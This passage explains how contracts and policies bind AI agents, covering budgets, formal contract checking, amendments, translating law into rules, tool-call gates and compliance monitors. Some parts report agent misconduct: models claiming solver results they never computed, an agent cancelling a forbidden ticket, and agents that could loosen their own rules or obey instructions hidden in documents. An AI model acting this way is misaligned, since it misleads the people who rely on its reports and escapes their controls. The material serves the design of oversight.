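Automatic enforcement also suits short-lived agents, which nobody can usefully punish. *Agent Contracts* describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Under its framework, a separate program would have stopped them. An agent contract in this sense lists the inputs, the outputs, the permitted skills, a budget for each resource, a time limit, the success criteria and the conditions for stopping. Each criterion has a weight, and the agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up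 to at least a threshold:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the agent meets criterion φᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. If working code has a weight of 0.7, a clear summary has a weight of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.8, the agent has to deliver both.

In one experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With contracts they used an average of 3,461 tokens (units of text) per problem, against 34,606 without. They solved 52.9% of the problems with contracts and 60.0% without. This difference in solve rates was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in the solve rate. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds instead of six, so a cap on rounds alone might have saved many of the same tokens.

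Even this enforcement has a gap, because the monitor receives the token count for a language model call only after the call ends. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

### Checking a contract before signing it

Symboleo is a language for writing whole contracts. Its basic concepts include obligations, powers, parties, roles, assets and events, according to *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025). According to *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024), the drafter of a Symboleo contract first defines the assets, roles and events, then names the contract and sets parameters such as quantities and deadlines, so that one template can serve many orders. The obligations and powers follow. The drafter can also add conditions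 that must hold at the start or the end, and constraints such as "the buyer and the seller are different".

The central part of the clinic's contract would look roughly like this:

```
Obligations
  delivery: Obligation(supplier, clinic, true,
              HappensBefore(delivered, deliveryDate));
  payment:  Obligation(clinic, supplier, Happens(accepted),
              HappensBefore(paid, paymentDate));
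Powers
  cancel:   Happens(Violated(delivery)) ->
              Power(clinic, supplier, true, Terminated(self));
```

The new power to cancel would let the clinic end the contract after a missed delivery instead of waiting indefinitely for the boxes.

Parvizimosaed and colleagues, in *Model-checking legal contracts with SymboleoPC*, present a tool that examines such a contract before anyone signs it. It uses a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a finite model allows. As Parvizimosaed and colleagues explain in a later article, that program is an existing one called nuXmv. The user writes the desired property in temporal logic, in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". The supplier might want to check this one:

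G (delivered → F (paymentDue ∨ rejected))

In words, whenever the supplier delivers, either payment eventually falls due or the clinic rejects the boxes. The clinic's original contract lacks this property because of the loophole about silence. A model checker could find a counterexample in which the supplier delivers on day 9, the clinic doesn't respond and the payment norm expires on day 12. Counting silence as acceptance removes the counterexample. Parvizimosaed and colleagues varied the size of the contracts and properties, and concluded that the tool can handle contracts of realistic size. A successful check covers only the formal model, so it can't guarantee that the clinic will pay or that the model matches the document the lawyers wrote.

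### Moving the delivery to day 12

On day 8 a road closes, and the supplier can't deliver before day 12. The clinic is willing to wait, so the parties draft version 2 of the contract. The clinic's agent may only order and pay, so someone else at the clinic has to confirm the new version.

Five obligations are open on day 8, and the amendment has to deal with all of them:

| Obligation | State on day 8 | In version 2 |
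|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers by day 10 | Binding | Replaced by delivery by day 12 |
| Supplier cuts the price by 2% for each day after day 10 | Not yet triggered | Replaced, with days counted from day 12 |
| Clinic accepts or rejects within 2 days of delivery | Not yet triggered | Carried over |
| Clinic pays within 5 days of acceptance | Not yet triggered | Carried over |
| Supplier keeps the order data confidential | Binding | Carried over |

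The payment duty is easy to forget because nobody owes any money yet. If version 2 contained only the new delivery terms, the clinic could receive the boxes and owe nothing. Wang and colleagues' software therefore takes the list of obligations from its own record of the contract and rejects any amendment that leaves one out.

When the parties amend the contract, they must treat each old obligation in one of five ways: carry it over, record it as performed, excuse it under an exception, record a breach, or have the party entitled to performance waive it. They can carry over an obligation only if its content stays the same. For the delivery, the clinic waives the old date, and a new obligation replaces the old one in the same step.

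The check guarantees that every obligation gets a treatment, but not that it gets the right one. Someone could carry over the price cut by mistake and leave the number 10 in its formula. If the supplier then delivers on day 12 and the rest of the log stays the same, the results are:

| | No amendment | Price cut still counted from day 10 | Price cut counted from day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on day 12 | Two days late | On time | On time |
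| Price | €864 | €864 | €900 |
| Payment of €864 on day 19 | One day late | One day late | One day late and €36 short |

Version 1 stays in force until both parties have confirmed version 2. If the clinic hasn't replied by the end of day 10, the supplier is in breach on day 11, since the contract makes no exception for road closures. The parties could have avoided this with a clause that gave the supplier two extra days after a confirmed closure. Using it wouldn't require a new version. The software would check the evidence and record the extension once, so the supplier couldn't claim it again for the same closure.

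If the parties agree on the new date only on day 11, the supplier is already late. Christie and colleagues suggest that Hercule could store successive versions of the norms and evaluate each contract under the latest one. The supplier's breach would then no longer appear in the results. In Wang and colleagues' model, the clinic has to decide explicitly whether to waive the delay.

### Testing the amendment check

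Wang and colleagues tested this check and several others on simulated business cases. Each of five tests had 100 cases: 50 were ordinary and 50 contained a trap, such as evidence from a different contract or an amendment that omitted an obligation. Language-model agents worked through every case twice, once with all the checks and once with some removed, for a total of 1,000 runs. A run counted as correct only if every obligation ended in the state that the case required.

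| Check removed | Trap cases correct (of 50), with all checks / with check removed | Ordinary cases correct (of 50), with all checks / with check removed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the list of obligations from the record | 37 / 16 | 30 / 30 |
| Including obligations not yet triggered | 1 / 10 | 29 / 21 |
| Replacing obligations in one indivisible step | 0 / 0 | 31 / 35 |
| Requiring all affected parties to sign before closing | 31 / 37 | 30 / 30 |
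| Three of these checks, plus a ban on unverified evidence | 30 / 41 | 31 / 35 |

The first row has the clearest result. On the trap cases, the agents were right 74% of the time with the check and 32% without it (p = 0.00025 after correction for five tests). In 24 pairs of runs, only the run with the check was correct, and in three pairs, only the run without it was. The check may have worked partly by guiding the agents. In 17 of those 24 pairs, the run without the check went wrong well before the end, when the agents repeated themselves or stopped early.

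In the second row, for duties like the clinic's payment, the result went the other way (p = 0.016). The records don't detail the agents' actions, so Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the check blocked legitimate progress or its absence let agents take improper shortcuts. They ran 40 new cases on the first two checks with fuller records. Every run in the second test failed, with or without the check, because of an unrelated problem. The agents first asked for approval of a new freight charge in the buyer's name, but most drafts named the logistics company, and the simulation didn't allow a corrected request. It is still unknown whether this check helps agents, but a contract that dropped the payment duty would be wrong either way.

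The new cases didn't reproduce the first result either. The agents got nine of ten trap cases right both with and without the check, but ten cases are too few to overturn a result based on 50. None of the other differences in the table was statistically significant after correction.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They simulated the companies, approvals and deliveries, built the test software themselves, and designed the trap cases around the flaws the checks address. The five tests used a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a stronger one might do better, especially on ordinary cases, where agents with every check succeeded only about 60% of the time. After an initial run of 400 episodes, the team changed the agents' interface, excluded those episodes and reused the same business data. It has published the manuscript and figures but not the underlying records, so outsiders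 can't yet recompute the results.

Amendments are also rare when agents have to manage them alone. In the experiment with 477 cases, the agents attempted one amendment in 954 runs, and it failed. Wang and colleagues report one complete success with a later version of the software, in which three agents formed a contract, amended it after a road closure, delivered the goods, paid and closed the file. But the contract's first version took effect at time 64 with a delivery deadline of 65, although transport took two units of time. The software had checked only that the deadline was in the future. The buyer later waived the delay.

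### Terms that one side can change

The clinic negotiated its contract with the supplier, but an agent that uses an online service usually has to accept terms that the provider wrote and can change. In Kadaboina's proposal for this situation, the provider publishes a numbered version of its terms, divided into clauses. The agent must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The provider then blocks any function governed by a disputed clause and leaves the rest available.

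Before each action, the agent also records which clause it consulted, what it decided and why. Kadaboina calls this proof of adherence, as opposed to proof of acceptance, which shows only that someone agreed to a document. Users of an earlier system that Kadaboina built for humans spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen.

In a demonstration, a data-analysis service's terms prohibited behavioural profiling. A marketing agent accepted the terms, then attempted an analysis for behavioural profiling. The agent's own software blocked the request and cited the clause. A second request, for statistical analysis, went through.

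Consent can lapse when the provider publishes new terms or when the agent's model, tools or instructions change, since a new model might interpret a clause differently. This would help a supplier worried about the clinic replacing its agent's model, but it relies on the agent to report the change. Kadaboina used a model checker to confirm nine properties, including that no agent can use a function without having consented. The check covered up to three updates of the terms and two changes to the agent.

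The name "proof of adherence" is too strong, because the agent writes the records itself. It can claim to have understood a prohibition and then ignore it, or give a false purpose for a request. Kadaboina acknowledges this and replies that a false record at least makes bad faith easier to demonstrate. The provider would need other evidence to find out what the agent did with the data.

The three frameworks capture different kinds of promise:

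| | Wang and colleagues | *Agent Contracts* | Kadaboina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Each company | One agent and any helpers | The agent that uses a service |
| What it must do | Deliver, pay or otherwise perform for the other company | Finish a task within a budget | Follow the provider's terms |
| Who can change the terms | The affected companies together | Whoever assigned the task | The provider, after which the agent must consent again |
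| After a breach | The record supports a remedy | A monitor stops the agent | The record supports a complaint |

An agent contract is closer to an instruction than to a promise, because the agent's operator sets the limits and software enforces them. The clinic could still use all three frameworks for one purchase, with a contract for the boxes, a budget for the agent's search and a consent record for the marketplace where it finds the supplier.

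A change in the marketplace's terms could then interrupt the order. If the terms changed on day 11 and consent lapsed with each new version, the supplier's agent couldn't use the marketplace again until it had reviewed the new version, even in the middle of arranging the delivery. Kadaboina suggests a grace period for unfinished tasks but doesn't specify its rules.

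## Turning legal and policy text into rules

The clinic's payment term was easy to encode because it already contained a number, "within 5 days of acceptance". Many contracts are less specific. Suppose the clinic's lawyers had written "the buyer shall pay promptly after acceptance". Whoever turns that sentence into a rule has to supply a number, and that number determines whether the clinic's payment on day 19 was late.

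### From a sentence to a rule

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into clauses that each contain one norm. "The buyer shall pay promptly and keep the seller's prices secret" becomes two.
2. For each clause, find the party, the type of norm, the binding condition and the conformance condition. Here they are the buyer, an obligation ("shall"), acceptance and payment.
3. Link every term to something in the event log. The buyer is the clinic, acceptance is the `Accepted` entry (under whatever counts-as rule the parties chose), and payment is a `Paid` entry for the right amount.
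4. Write the rule in the chosen language.
5. Run it on test cases whose answers the parties agreed before anyone wrote the code.

The original wording should stay next to each rule. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability by design* that the mapping from text to rule implicitly contains an explanation of the rule, and a later reader can recover that explanation only if both the text and the rule are still available.

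The second step can be harder than it looks. Roshankish and Fornara discuss an Italian law that stops libraries lending a DVD until two years after its release. Each release binds every library in the country, so the encoder can't name a single party, and many libraries can violate the same norm. The encoder can sometimes choose the type of norm too. Roshankish and Fornara give the example of a rule that students must return to their classrooms within five minutes of the bell. They suggest rewriting it as a ban on being in the courtyard after five minutes, because a program then needs to record only the students who are still there. However, a student who hides in the library breaks only the original rule.

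In the clinic's clause, the trouble comes at step 3, because nothing in the log corresponds to "promptly". The encoder has several options, and they give different results for the same payment:

| Encoding of "promptly" | The clinic's payment, 6 days after acceptance |
|---|---|
| Within 5 days | Late |
| Within 14 days | On time |
| A named person decides each time | Unknown until that person answers |
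| On time up to 5 days, late after 30, and a person decides in between | Goes to the person |

The first two are easy to compute but more precise than the contract, so both parties need to agree to the number. The third is faithful to the text, but the program can no longer detect a late payment automatically. The fourth is probably the best compromise if the parties won't settle on a single number, since it gives an automatic answer for very quick and very slow payments.

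*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) says that people used to see coding law as largely literal translation, and that researchers now question this. A literal translation of the clinic's clause would contain a condition called `promptly` that no program could evaluate.

### What language models get right and wrong

Experienced coders can encode only four or five pages of law a day, according to *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). A language model is therefore an attractive substitute.

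In an early study, *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, Haque and Singh (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract norms from 150 contract clauses, mostly about ending a contract or a change in a company's ownership. They picked 100 clauses at random and 50 for difficult logic, such as "unless" or several conditions joined by "and". For each norm, the model had to give the type, the two parties, the binding condition and the conformance condition. Haque and Singh describe the model's errors but don't count them, so the study has no accuracy score.

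| Error | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Wrong type | A party that "may terminate" also got a commitment to terminate |
| Wrong party | The model named an outside company as the other party to a permission |
| Missing detail | An end date and a 30-day notice period disappeared |
| Invention | "VS", short for VirtualScopics, became "Vendor Services" |
| Misread "and" | The second of two conditions became the required act |
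| Empty field | A norm had no binding condition although the clause stated one |

The norm extracted from the VirtualScopics clause has a worse error than the invented name. Under the clause, the company may not refer certain work to other providers unless a firm called PPD declines to bid. The model made PPD's refusal the condition for the ban, so the extracted norm forbids the referral when the contract allows it.

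Haque and Singh's grading is also open to question. They say termination is usually a power, but an extraction they present as fully correct labels a company's right to terminate as an authorisation. The labels are evidently hard to apply, even for people who helped define them.

Horner and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on the complaint-handling part of an Australian telecoms code, and compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written by hand. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code did best. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion. Its precision was therefore 80% and its recall 69%, which gives an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.74. In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

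Conditions and omissions caused more trouble. One output listed four situations in which a phone company may close a complaint, but left out the rule that the company must otherwise keep the complaint open. In a system that allows whatever the rules don't forbid, the company could then close any complaint, and the four permissions would have no effect.

A translation can also look complete and still give wrong answers when a program runs it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The models either answered directly, translated both texts into logic and judged the result themselves, or translated them and passed the result to a solver called Z3. Z3 finds that the clause implies the statement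 if the clause and the statement's negation can't both be true.

| Model | Model answers directly | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 48%. Translation followed by Z3 beat a direct answer only for Claude. The scores in the middle column are higher but are a less trustworthy test of the formulas, because the models sometimes reported a plausible answer without running the solver, even though the prompt told them to. They also filled gaps in the formulas with assumptions that nobody had written down. A clinic and a supplier that want a rule to give them both the same answer need the method in the last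 column.

Code that runs can also omit behaviour the contract requires or add behaviour it doesn't call for. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) examined 20 smart contracts generated by four models. Claude Sonnet covered more of the required behaviour than Gemini Pro and GPT-4o, but it also added more that the contract didn't call for.

*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that the rules it produces from company policy closely match ones written by people, but warns that its small rule language may not capture time limits. *PolicyGuard* (2026) turns a company's guidance on non-disclosure agreements into fixed rules built from small questions, such as whether an agreement covers oral disclosure. A language model answers the questions from the text of each agreement, and ordinary logic combines the answers into a risk report, so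 a lawyer who doubts the report can find the answer that led to it.

The strongest models now translate much better than these scores suggest, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated textbook statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. A judge model accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% for the older GPT-5.2 under the same one-attempt conditions. A further review attributed most of the remaining rejections to the judge, and at most four per model to the translation. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Mathematics also has agreed definitions, whereas a word like "promptly" doesn't specify a number of days, however good the model translating it is.

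### When experts disagree

A score like 0.74 assumes that the experts' rules are the correct ones. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. In a second phase, the coders first agreed on a common set of terms and then wrote their rules separately. The table shows how much of their work matched:

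| | Terms, identical | Terms, same meaning | Rules, identical | Rules, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0–10% | About 50% | 0% | About 3% |
| After agreeing on terms | 30–56% | 85% | 10–30% | 26–53% |

Agreeing on terms first evidently helps and takes little effort, so the clinic and the supplier should do it before either writes a rule. But even with shared terms, the coders wrote rules with the same meaning only about half the time at best. A model's score of 0.74 therefore measures how closely its rules match one team's reading of the code, and another human team might score no higher.

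The expert rules for the telecoms code also have gaps. One clause requires phone companies to explain their priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timetable or who want urgent treatment, but the expert rules cover only the first group. Some models covered both and lost marks for differing from the expert rules. The number of expert rules is also uncertain, since their creators reported 36 in the relevant part and Horner and colleagues counted 52.

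Horner and colleagues doubt that every legal system can have a true answer key for what its provisions mean. Where only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, provisions that nobody has disputed have no authoritative interpretation. Private contracts are easier in this respect because the parties can agree on what they meant.

Different rules can lead to the same decisions, so comparing their decisions is more useful than comparing the rules themselves. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models encoded ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing, and a solver searched each pair of encodings for cases on which they disagreed. The solver then reduced each case to the fewest facts that forced the disagreement, and a language model turned selected cases into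 short stories for a lawyer to read.

Encodings that looked alike often decided cases differently. On Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the models split evenly over whether it bans a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators disagree about that too. The method doesn't show which reading is right. It can also miss disagreements if the matching is wrong, and Vernie and Grabmair could not measure matching errors directly. It is still good for finding questions that a person needs to answer. For the clinic's clause, two encodings with limits of 5 and 14 days would produce a story about a buyer who pays on the sixth day, and the parties could settle the point before it cost anyone money.

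### Forty clauses at 95%

A translator that gets 95% of clauses right sounds reliable. But if a contract has 40 clauses and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. On average, two clauses will be wrong. For a 90% chance of a fully correct contract, the translator would have to get each clause right about 99.7% of the time.

In practice, errors are correlated because clauses share terms. Suppose the 40 clauses form eight groups of five, and each group depends on one defined term, such as "acceptance". If the translator misreads a term 5% of the time and each misreading makes all five clauses wrong, the chance that all 40 are right rises to 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The average is still two wrong clauses per contract, but the errors come in groups of five. Cross-references have a similar effect. In Horner and colleagues' tests, the models wrote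 a condition such as "the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but didn't reuse it when they encoded clause 8.2.1(c), so the condition wasn't linked to the clause it referred to.

Different models can also misinterpret a policy in the same way. *AudAgent* (2025) has several models encode the same privacy policy and combines their answers by voting. Voting removes a mistake that only one model makes, but if most of them encode "may" as "must", the wrong version wins. Users can correct the result by hand before *AudAgent* relies on it, and they should check its meaning as well as its format.

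### Checking the translation

*Translating back.* Someone who hasn't seen the original turns the rule back into prose, and the parties compare the two. For the clinic, the result might be "the buyer must pay by the end of the fifth day after acceptance". A lawyer will notice at once that the five-day limit is new. The check fails if the translator relies on the names in the code. Someone who sees only a call to `isPrompt` will write "promptly" even if the function allows 50 days, so the translator needs to read the definitions too.

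Language models can do both the translating and the comparing, but *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) advises against relying on them. The paper reproduced another project's 97% accuracy score with such a pipeline, but still concluded that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty. In *Beyond Compilation*, the judge model graded the two translations differently in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

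The parties should choose test cases from the text before they see the code. The cases should include the last permitted day, the day after it, a rejected delivery and a delivery that nobody has responded to. If the parties can't agree on the expected answer, they have found a vague term. Handwritten cases may not be enough. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on writing formal specifications of what a program may receive and what it must return. None solved every task within ten attempts, and automatically generated tests rejected some wrong answers that the handwritten tests would have accepted.

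A solver can prove that no situation makes payment both obligatory and forbidden, or that every acceptance leads to a due date. AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. But, as with a model checker, a successful proof shows only that the rules have the stated property, not that they match the text. If someone types 50 days in place of 5, both proofs still succeed. De Vos and colleagues use *verification* for checking whether a system's design respects its policies, and *validation* for checking whether the policies represent what the people affected need. Easier proofs help with verification, but people still have to do the validation.

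*Joint review.* Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on the GDPR, argue that legal experts have to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. An engineer can read the notation but may not notice where a formula departs from the law. The legal expert and the engineer therefore need to review the rules together, with the engineer explaining what each rule does in a concrete case. A single reviewer can easily miss errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test in which ChatGPT-4 translated four legal statements into code. The author judged the results alone and overlooked three of the failures until preparing the paper.

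The four checks catch different mistakes. If the clinic can do only two, test cases and joint review are probably the best choice, because both compare the rule with what the parties meant.

### Who may approve a rule that an agent drafted

The clinic might ask its purchasing agent to draft the rules, since the agent already reads the contract. The agent would then be writing the standard for its own payments. If it defined "promptly" as "within 30 days", its payment on day 19 would be on time. It could do this without a motive, by making a mistake or following instructions hidden in a supplier's document.

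Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. They study dataspaces, networks in which organisations share data under machine-readable agreements. They looked at four systems that use language models to write policies or the vocabularies those policies use, and found that none included a step for authorising the result for use. They propose letting agents draft rules but never put them into force. A person reviews the draft, and a separate service that no agent can reach then issues an approval. The approval contains a hash of the exact draft, works once and soon expires. The publishing system refuses any draft without a matching approval, so an agent that changes a number after the review has to start again.

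This stops the agent from publishing a rule, but not from misleading the person who approves it. Of the 90 changes that Lee and Lee tested on their data-sharing agreement, 75 would have altered what it allowed or required if left unchecked. They therefore compare each draft with the version in force and send any relaxation to two reviewers. A narrow definition of "relaxation" missed 33 of the 69 text changes that had an effect. A broad one caught all 69 but also flagged 15 harmless changes. Neither caught the six reclassifications mentioned earlier, so Lee and Lee also send every change of category to the reviewers. The clinic should likewise send every change to the definition of "promptly" to reviewers, even if the definition is in a separate file from the payment rule.

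Reviewers have limited time and may approve whatever arrives when they are tired, so Lee and Lee cap the number of flagged drafts each person handles and let the rest wait. In their simulations, which combined the narrow definition with the review of category changes, a central team needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending mostly on how many drafts each organisation submitted. Lee and Lee did not measure how much extra work the broad definition would cause. They also did not test how often reviewers notice a bad change once the filter has flagged it, although the whole arrangement depends on reviewers noticing these changes.

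In a dataspace, the data provider publishes its own policy, so its reviewer can approve a draft. A contract needs approval from both sides, because a longer payment period costs the supplier money. The clinic's approver should be someone who could have agreed to the original clause. The purchasing agent's credential lets it order and pay, but not decide what "promptly" means.

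## Checking what the agent does

Once the clinic and the supplier have approved their rules, a program can apply them before or after the agent acts. It can stop an action that would break a rule (prevention, which the research literature calls regimentation), or let the action happen and search the event log for breaches (detection).

### Blocking a breach or finding it afterwards

Prevention is most useful when a breach does irreversible harm. If the agent pays €900 to a stranger, finding out the next morning may be too late to recover the money. Detection also requires a complete log and someone to act on the results, while blocking the payment as it is made requires neither.

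The drawback, which Singh and Chopra raised against smart contracts, is that a rule nobody can break leaves no room for a justified exception. Suppose a burst pipe ruins the clinic's gloves on a Saturday, and the only listed supplier that can deliver on Sunday charges €1,150. A hard block at €1,000 would leave the clinic without gloves on Monday. If the clinic relied on detection, the agent could place the order and the office manager could approve it afterwards. But the agent could also exceed the limit for a bad reason, and the clinic would find out too late. For the spending limits, a reasonable compromise is a block that a named person can lift, with the reason on record, but it helps only if someone is on call at weekends.

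Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, point out that a constraint agents are unable to violate looks more like a physical law than a norm. Their practical test is whether something happens inside the computer system, where designers can block it, or outside, where they can only regulate it. A bank's software can keep an account from going below zero, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance.

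The clinic's norms divide in much the same way:

| Norm | Can software block a breach? | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Listed suppliers only, €1,000 per order | Yes, when the agent places the order | Comparing the order with the credential |
| €3,000 a month | Yes, if every order goes through one ledger | Adding up the month's orders |
| No onward delegation | Partly, because suppliers can refuse a helper's order | An order signed with an unknown key |
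| Delivery by day 10 | No | No delivery in the log by the end of day 10 |
| Payment within 5 days of acceptance | Only if the money is already on deposit | No payment in the log by the deadline |
| Reduced price after late delivery | Yes, the clinic's software can refuse to pay more than €864 | Comparing the payment with the delivery date |
| Confidential order data | Only on channels that the supplier's software controls | The data turn up somewhere else |

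No program can make a lorry arrive on day 10. Confidentiality is harder still, because the clinic can't install software in the supplier's offices.

### A gate on each tool call

A language-model agent acts by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as an order for 90 boxes at €10. Ordinary software then carries out the call. A gate is a program between the agent and this software that decides whether to allow the call.

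Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe such a gate in detail in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They first called it PCAS and renamed it FORGE in an October revision. Its rules are written in Datalog, a restricted form of logic programming in which every query finishes. For each call, the gate collects three kinds of facts: the tool and its arguments, the verified identity of whoever is acting, and the earlier events the call may depend on, such as documents the agent has read.

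In a similar notation, the clinic's limits would look like this:

```
deny(A)  :- order(A, Seller, Price), not listed(Seller).
deny(A)  :- order(A, Seller, Price), Price > 1000.
deny(A)  :- order(A, Seller, Price), spent(S), S + Price > 3000.
allow(A) :- order(A, Seller, Price).
```

If any `deny` rule applies, the gate blocks the call, even if an `allow` rule applies too. If no rule applies, the result depends on a default setting. The clinic should set this default to refuse, because otherwise the agent could change a supplier's bank details, which none of the four rules covers.

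The order for 90 boxes would pass through the gate as follows:

1. The model proposes an order for €900. The gate suspends the call, so the supplier has received nothing yet.
2. The gate checks that the call comes from the clinic's purchasing agent and waits until its own record of earlier events is up to date.
3. It finds that the supplier is on the list and that the agent has spent €2,000 this month.
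4. It evaluates the rules. The price is below €1,000 and the new total would be €2,900, so only the `allow` rule applies.
5. It reserves the €900 in the clinic's ledger and sends the order, adding the password for the supplier's system. The model never sees the password.
6. It records the call, the decision and the version of the rules.

If the agent then tries to order €400 of gloves, the third rule blocks the call. The gate returns the reason, and the agent can look for a smaller pack or ask the office manager.

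The gate has to sit outside the language model because the model receives the clinic's policy and a supplier's document as parts of the same text, so a sentence in the document can influence it as much as the policy does. The gate is ordinary code, and no document can change how it compares €1,150 with €1,000. Keeping the password in the gate also matters, because an agent that tried to go around the gate could not log in.

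Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no forbidden action executes, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and the facts the gate uses are true. An agent with an unmonitored route to the supplier breaks the first condition, and an out-of-date supplier list breaks the second. The researchers also acknowledge that if an agent's software starts several tasks at once and the gate doesn't observe all of them, the gate's decisions may be based on an incomplete record.

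A gate could use the authorisation language Cedar, which can handle the clinic's limits if the application supplies the month's total with each request. But as Palumbo and colleagues note, Cedar evaluates the attributes of a request and can't trace a chain of earlier events. Enforcing a ban on sending anything derived from the order data would therefore require another program to do the tracing.

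### What a monitor can conclude from a log

A gate can't catch a missed deadline, because there is no call to examine. That requires a monitor, which reads the log as it grows and gives one of three verdicts on each norm:

- *satisfied*, if the party has complied whatever happens next
- *violated*, if the party has broken the norm whatever happens next
- *open*, if the outcome still depends on later events

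The clinic's payment norm, for example, is open on day 16 and violated from the start of day 19.

Some norms can never get one of the final verdicts, however long the log becomes:

| Form of the norm | Example | Can a log show that it was kept? | Can a log show that it was broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition without an end date | Never pass on the order data | No | Yes |
| Prohibition with an end date | Don't pass on the data for a year | Yes | Yes |
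| Duty without a deadline | Deliver the boxes | Yes | No |
| Duty with a deadline | Deliver the boxes by day 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Recurring duty without a deadline | Answer every complaint | No | No |

The first row is the clinic's data clause, which is never settled unless the supplier breaks it. A duty without a deadline has the opposite problem. It can be fulfilled but never shown to be broken, because a supplier that hasn't delivered after ten years could still deliver tomorrow. The recurring duty in the last row has both problems, since an unanswered complaint may still get an answer and another complaint may follow every answer. The parties can fix this by setting a deadline for each answer and an end date for the whole duty.

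Azzopardi, Pace and Schapachnik take a stricter view in *On Observing Contracts* (2018), writing that an obligation without an explicit or implicit time limit isn't an obligation. They study how to monitor smart contracts, which are supposed to carry out legal contracts but may contain programming mistakes. To catch these, they write the legal contract separately in a deontic logic and use a monitor to compare the program's behaviour with it.

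Their logic distinguishes an action that succeeds from one that the program blocks, so violations of a permission can be detected. Suppose the clinic tries to reject damaged boxes within the two days, but a bug in the smart contract blocks the request. An ordinary log would contain no rejection, and if silence counted as acceptance, the clinic would owe the price. Because their logic records the failed attempt, the monitor reports that the program blocked an action the clinic was permitted to take.

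Recording the attempt takes some work on Ethereum because a failed call undoes all its own effects, including any record of the call. Azzopardi and colleagues wrap each function in another that calls it and catches and records any failure. An event called a tick marks the end of each period, and the monitor then compares the actions it has collected with the contract. A party that controlled the ticks could end a period early and put the other party in breach, so their case study gives control of them to a third party. They report that monitoring often adds about 10–20% to the fee for running the smart contract.

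Under these rules, a party fulfils an obligation by attempting the required action, even if the program rejects the attempt. This is fair to a clinic whose payment the program wrongly rejects, but it also excuses a clinic whose payment fails because its account is empty. A contract that uses this method should specify which failed attempts count as fulfilment.

### How often agents follow a written policy

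Many developers just put the rules in the agent's prompt. The benchmark τ²-bench tests how well this works by having an agent serve a simulated customer under a company's policy manual. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the top score on the airline part of the test, 80.0%, in the 3 December 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's leaderboard, *τ²-Bench*.

An agent can fail this test without breaching policy. In one run, an agent made five correct changes to a customer's bookings but failed because it misstated the savings. Passing doesn't prove compliance either. When the right response is to refuse, the test checks only that the agent changed nothing, so an agent that ignores every request passes. An example from OpenRouter also shows the risk of relying on a prompt to enforce policy. When a customer asked to cancel a non-cancellable ticket, GPT-4o mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket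 and promised a refund of $208.

An organisation needs its agent to get the same case right every time. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which shares only its name with the tool for non-disclosure agreements, reports how often agents solved an airline task in all four of four runs. The policy was in the prompt:

| Model | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks where the agent should refuse | 26 tasks where it should act |
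|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 75% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 96% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 75% | 23% |

Succeeding on all four runs is a demanding standard, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would do so on only about 66% of the tasks (0.9⁴). Even so, the columns differ a great deal, because the models were much better at refusing than at making a permitted change with all the required steps, such as asking the customer to confirm. These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may be more consistent.

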